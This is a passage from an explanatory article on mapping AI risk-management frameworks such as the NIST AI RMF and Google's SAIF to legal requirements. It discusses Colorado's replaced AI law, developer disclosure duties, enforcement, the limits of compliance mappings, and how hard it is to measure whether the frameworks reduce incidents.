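A mapping could serve as an index to these documents, but a court would have to look at the documents themselves. The chapter doesn't define "substantially complies", so a court would also have to decide how much of the Profile is enough. If NIST revises the Profile, an earlier mapping may no longer support the defence.

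Many disputes may end before a court considers any of this. Before suing, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, document the fix and change its policies. After those 60 days, penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't.

### The defence that Colorado repealed

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required organisations to take reasonable care when using AI for important decisions about people. They could have demonstrated that care with a risk management programme consistent with the AI RMF, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The 2024 law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which doesn't mention NIST.

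The replacement drops the duty of reasonable care, the obligation to maintain a risk management programme and the affirmative defences (which a defendant has to raise and prove), according to *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon. Under the replacement, complying with the new rules doesn't excuse a breach of any other law. A company that mapped its controls to the AI RMF to qualify for Colorado's defence no longer has that reason to do so.

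The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the January date on 20 November.

The law applies to automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. It could help some customers find out more about what they buy. Developers of these tools will have to tell the organisations that use them about:

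- the intended uses, and known harmful or inappropriate ones
- the categories of data used in training, as far as they know them
- known limitations and risks
- how to monitor the tool and have a person review its decisions
- any update likely to have a material effect on its results.

The company that screens CVs would know from the last item when to repeat its tests. But developers can protect trade secrets, and the law doesn't specifically require them to share the results of security tests. The online shop would probably learn nothing under this law, because it doesn't cover refunds for household goods.

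A regulator in Colorado would mainly want to see notices to consumers, records of human review, version numbers and logs of changes, all of which organisations must keep for at least three years. These records overlap with a good evidence log for the AI RMF, so the work is still useful even though the defence no longer exists.

It is uncertain how strictly the state will enforce the law. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, quotes the attorney general's office as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this statement doesn't bind the office and that businesses can't plan around it. The Chamber wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of companies' obligations.

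### Whether mappings are worth the effort

The best argument for a mapping is that it reveals gaps people often don't notice. For example, a company that has worked only from SAIF may not realise that it has no plan for a supplier's failure until it compares SAIF with the NIST framework. Shared codes also help organisations talk to each other. If a bank asks a supplier about MANAGE 3.1, both can read the same sentence and discuss the evidence rather than what the question means.

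The opposing argument is that a mapping encourages organisations to do whatever is easiest to record in a spreadsheet. A manager with 30 empty rows and a deadline can write 30 policies in a week, but testing 30 controls might take months. Madhavan and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that too much emphasis on compliance can create a false sense of security. They add that rewards and penalties tied to minimum standards may give organisations little reason to exceed them.

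The online shop illustrates both arguments. The list of target items prompted the analyst to examine refunds, but only the test revealed how large they could be. If the analyst had spent the time improving the spreadsheet instead, the shop would still have had the same vulnerability. It is sensible to stop refining a mapping once it is clear enough to show what to test next. Managers should also avoid making the coverage percentage a target for staff, since the easiest way to raise it is to write more documents.

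### Whether adopting a framework reduces incidents

In February 2025 Madhavan and colleagues wrote that the premise that compliance ensures protection "has not been fully tested", and their audit of documents didn't test it either. A completed mapping to either framework is not evidence that an organisation will have fewer incidents.

Industry-wide totals can't show whether the frameworks reduce breaches. Madhavan and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, recorded 55 more AI-related security breaches in 2023 than the year before. NIST and Google both released their frameworks in 2023, but that is no reason to blame them for the rise. Far more people were using AI that year, and journalists were paying more attention to its failures.

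Comparing organisations that adopted a framework with those that didn't is more promising, but it has two pitfalls. First, careful organisations may be more likely to adopt a framework, and they would have had fewer incidents anyway. Second, both frameworks encourage monitoring, which can make adopters look worse by revealing more of their incidents. Suppose an adopter has ten incidents and notices eight, while a similar company without a framework has 20 and notices two. The adopter would report four times as many incidents despite having half as many. Researchers could reduce this second problem by counting only harms that come to light regardless of monitoring, such as money missing from customers' accounts or stolen records offered for sale.
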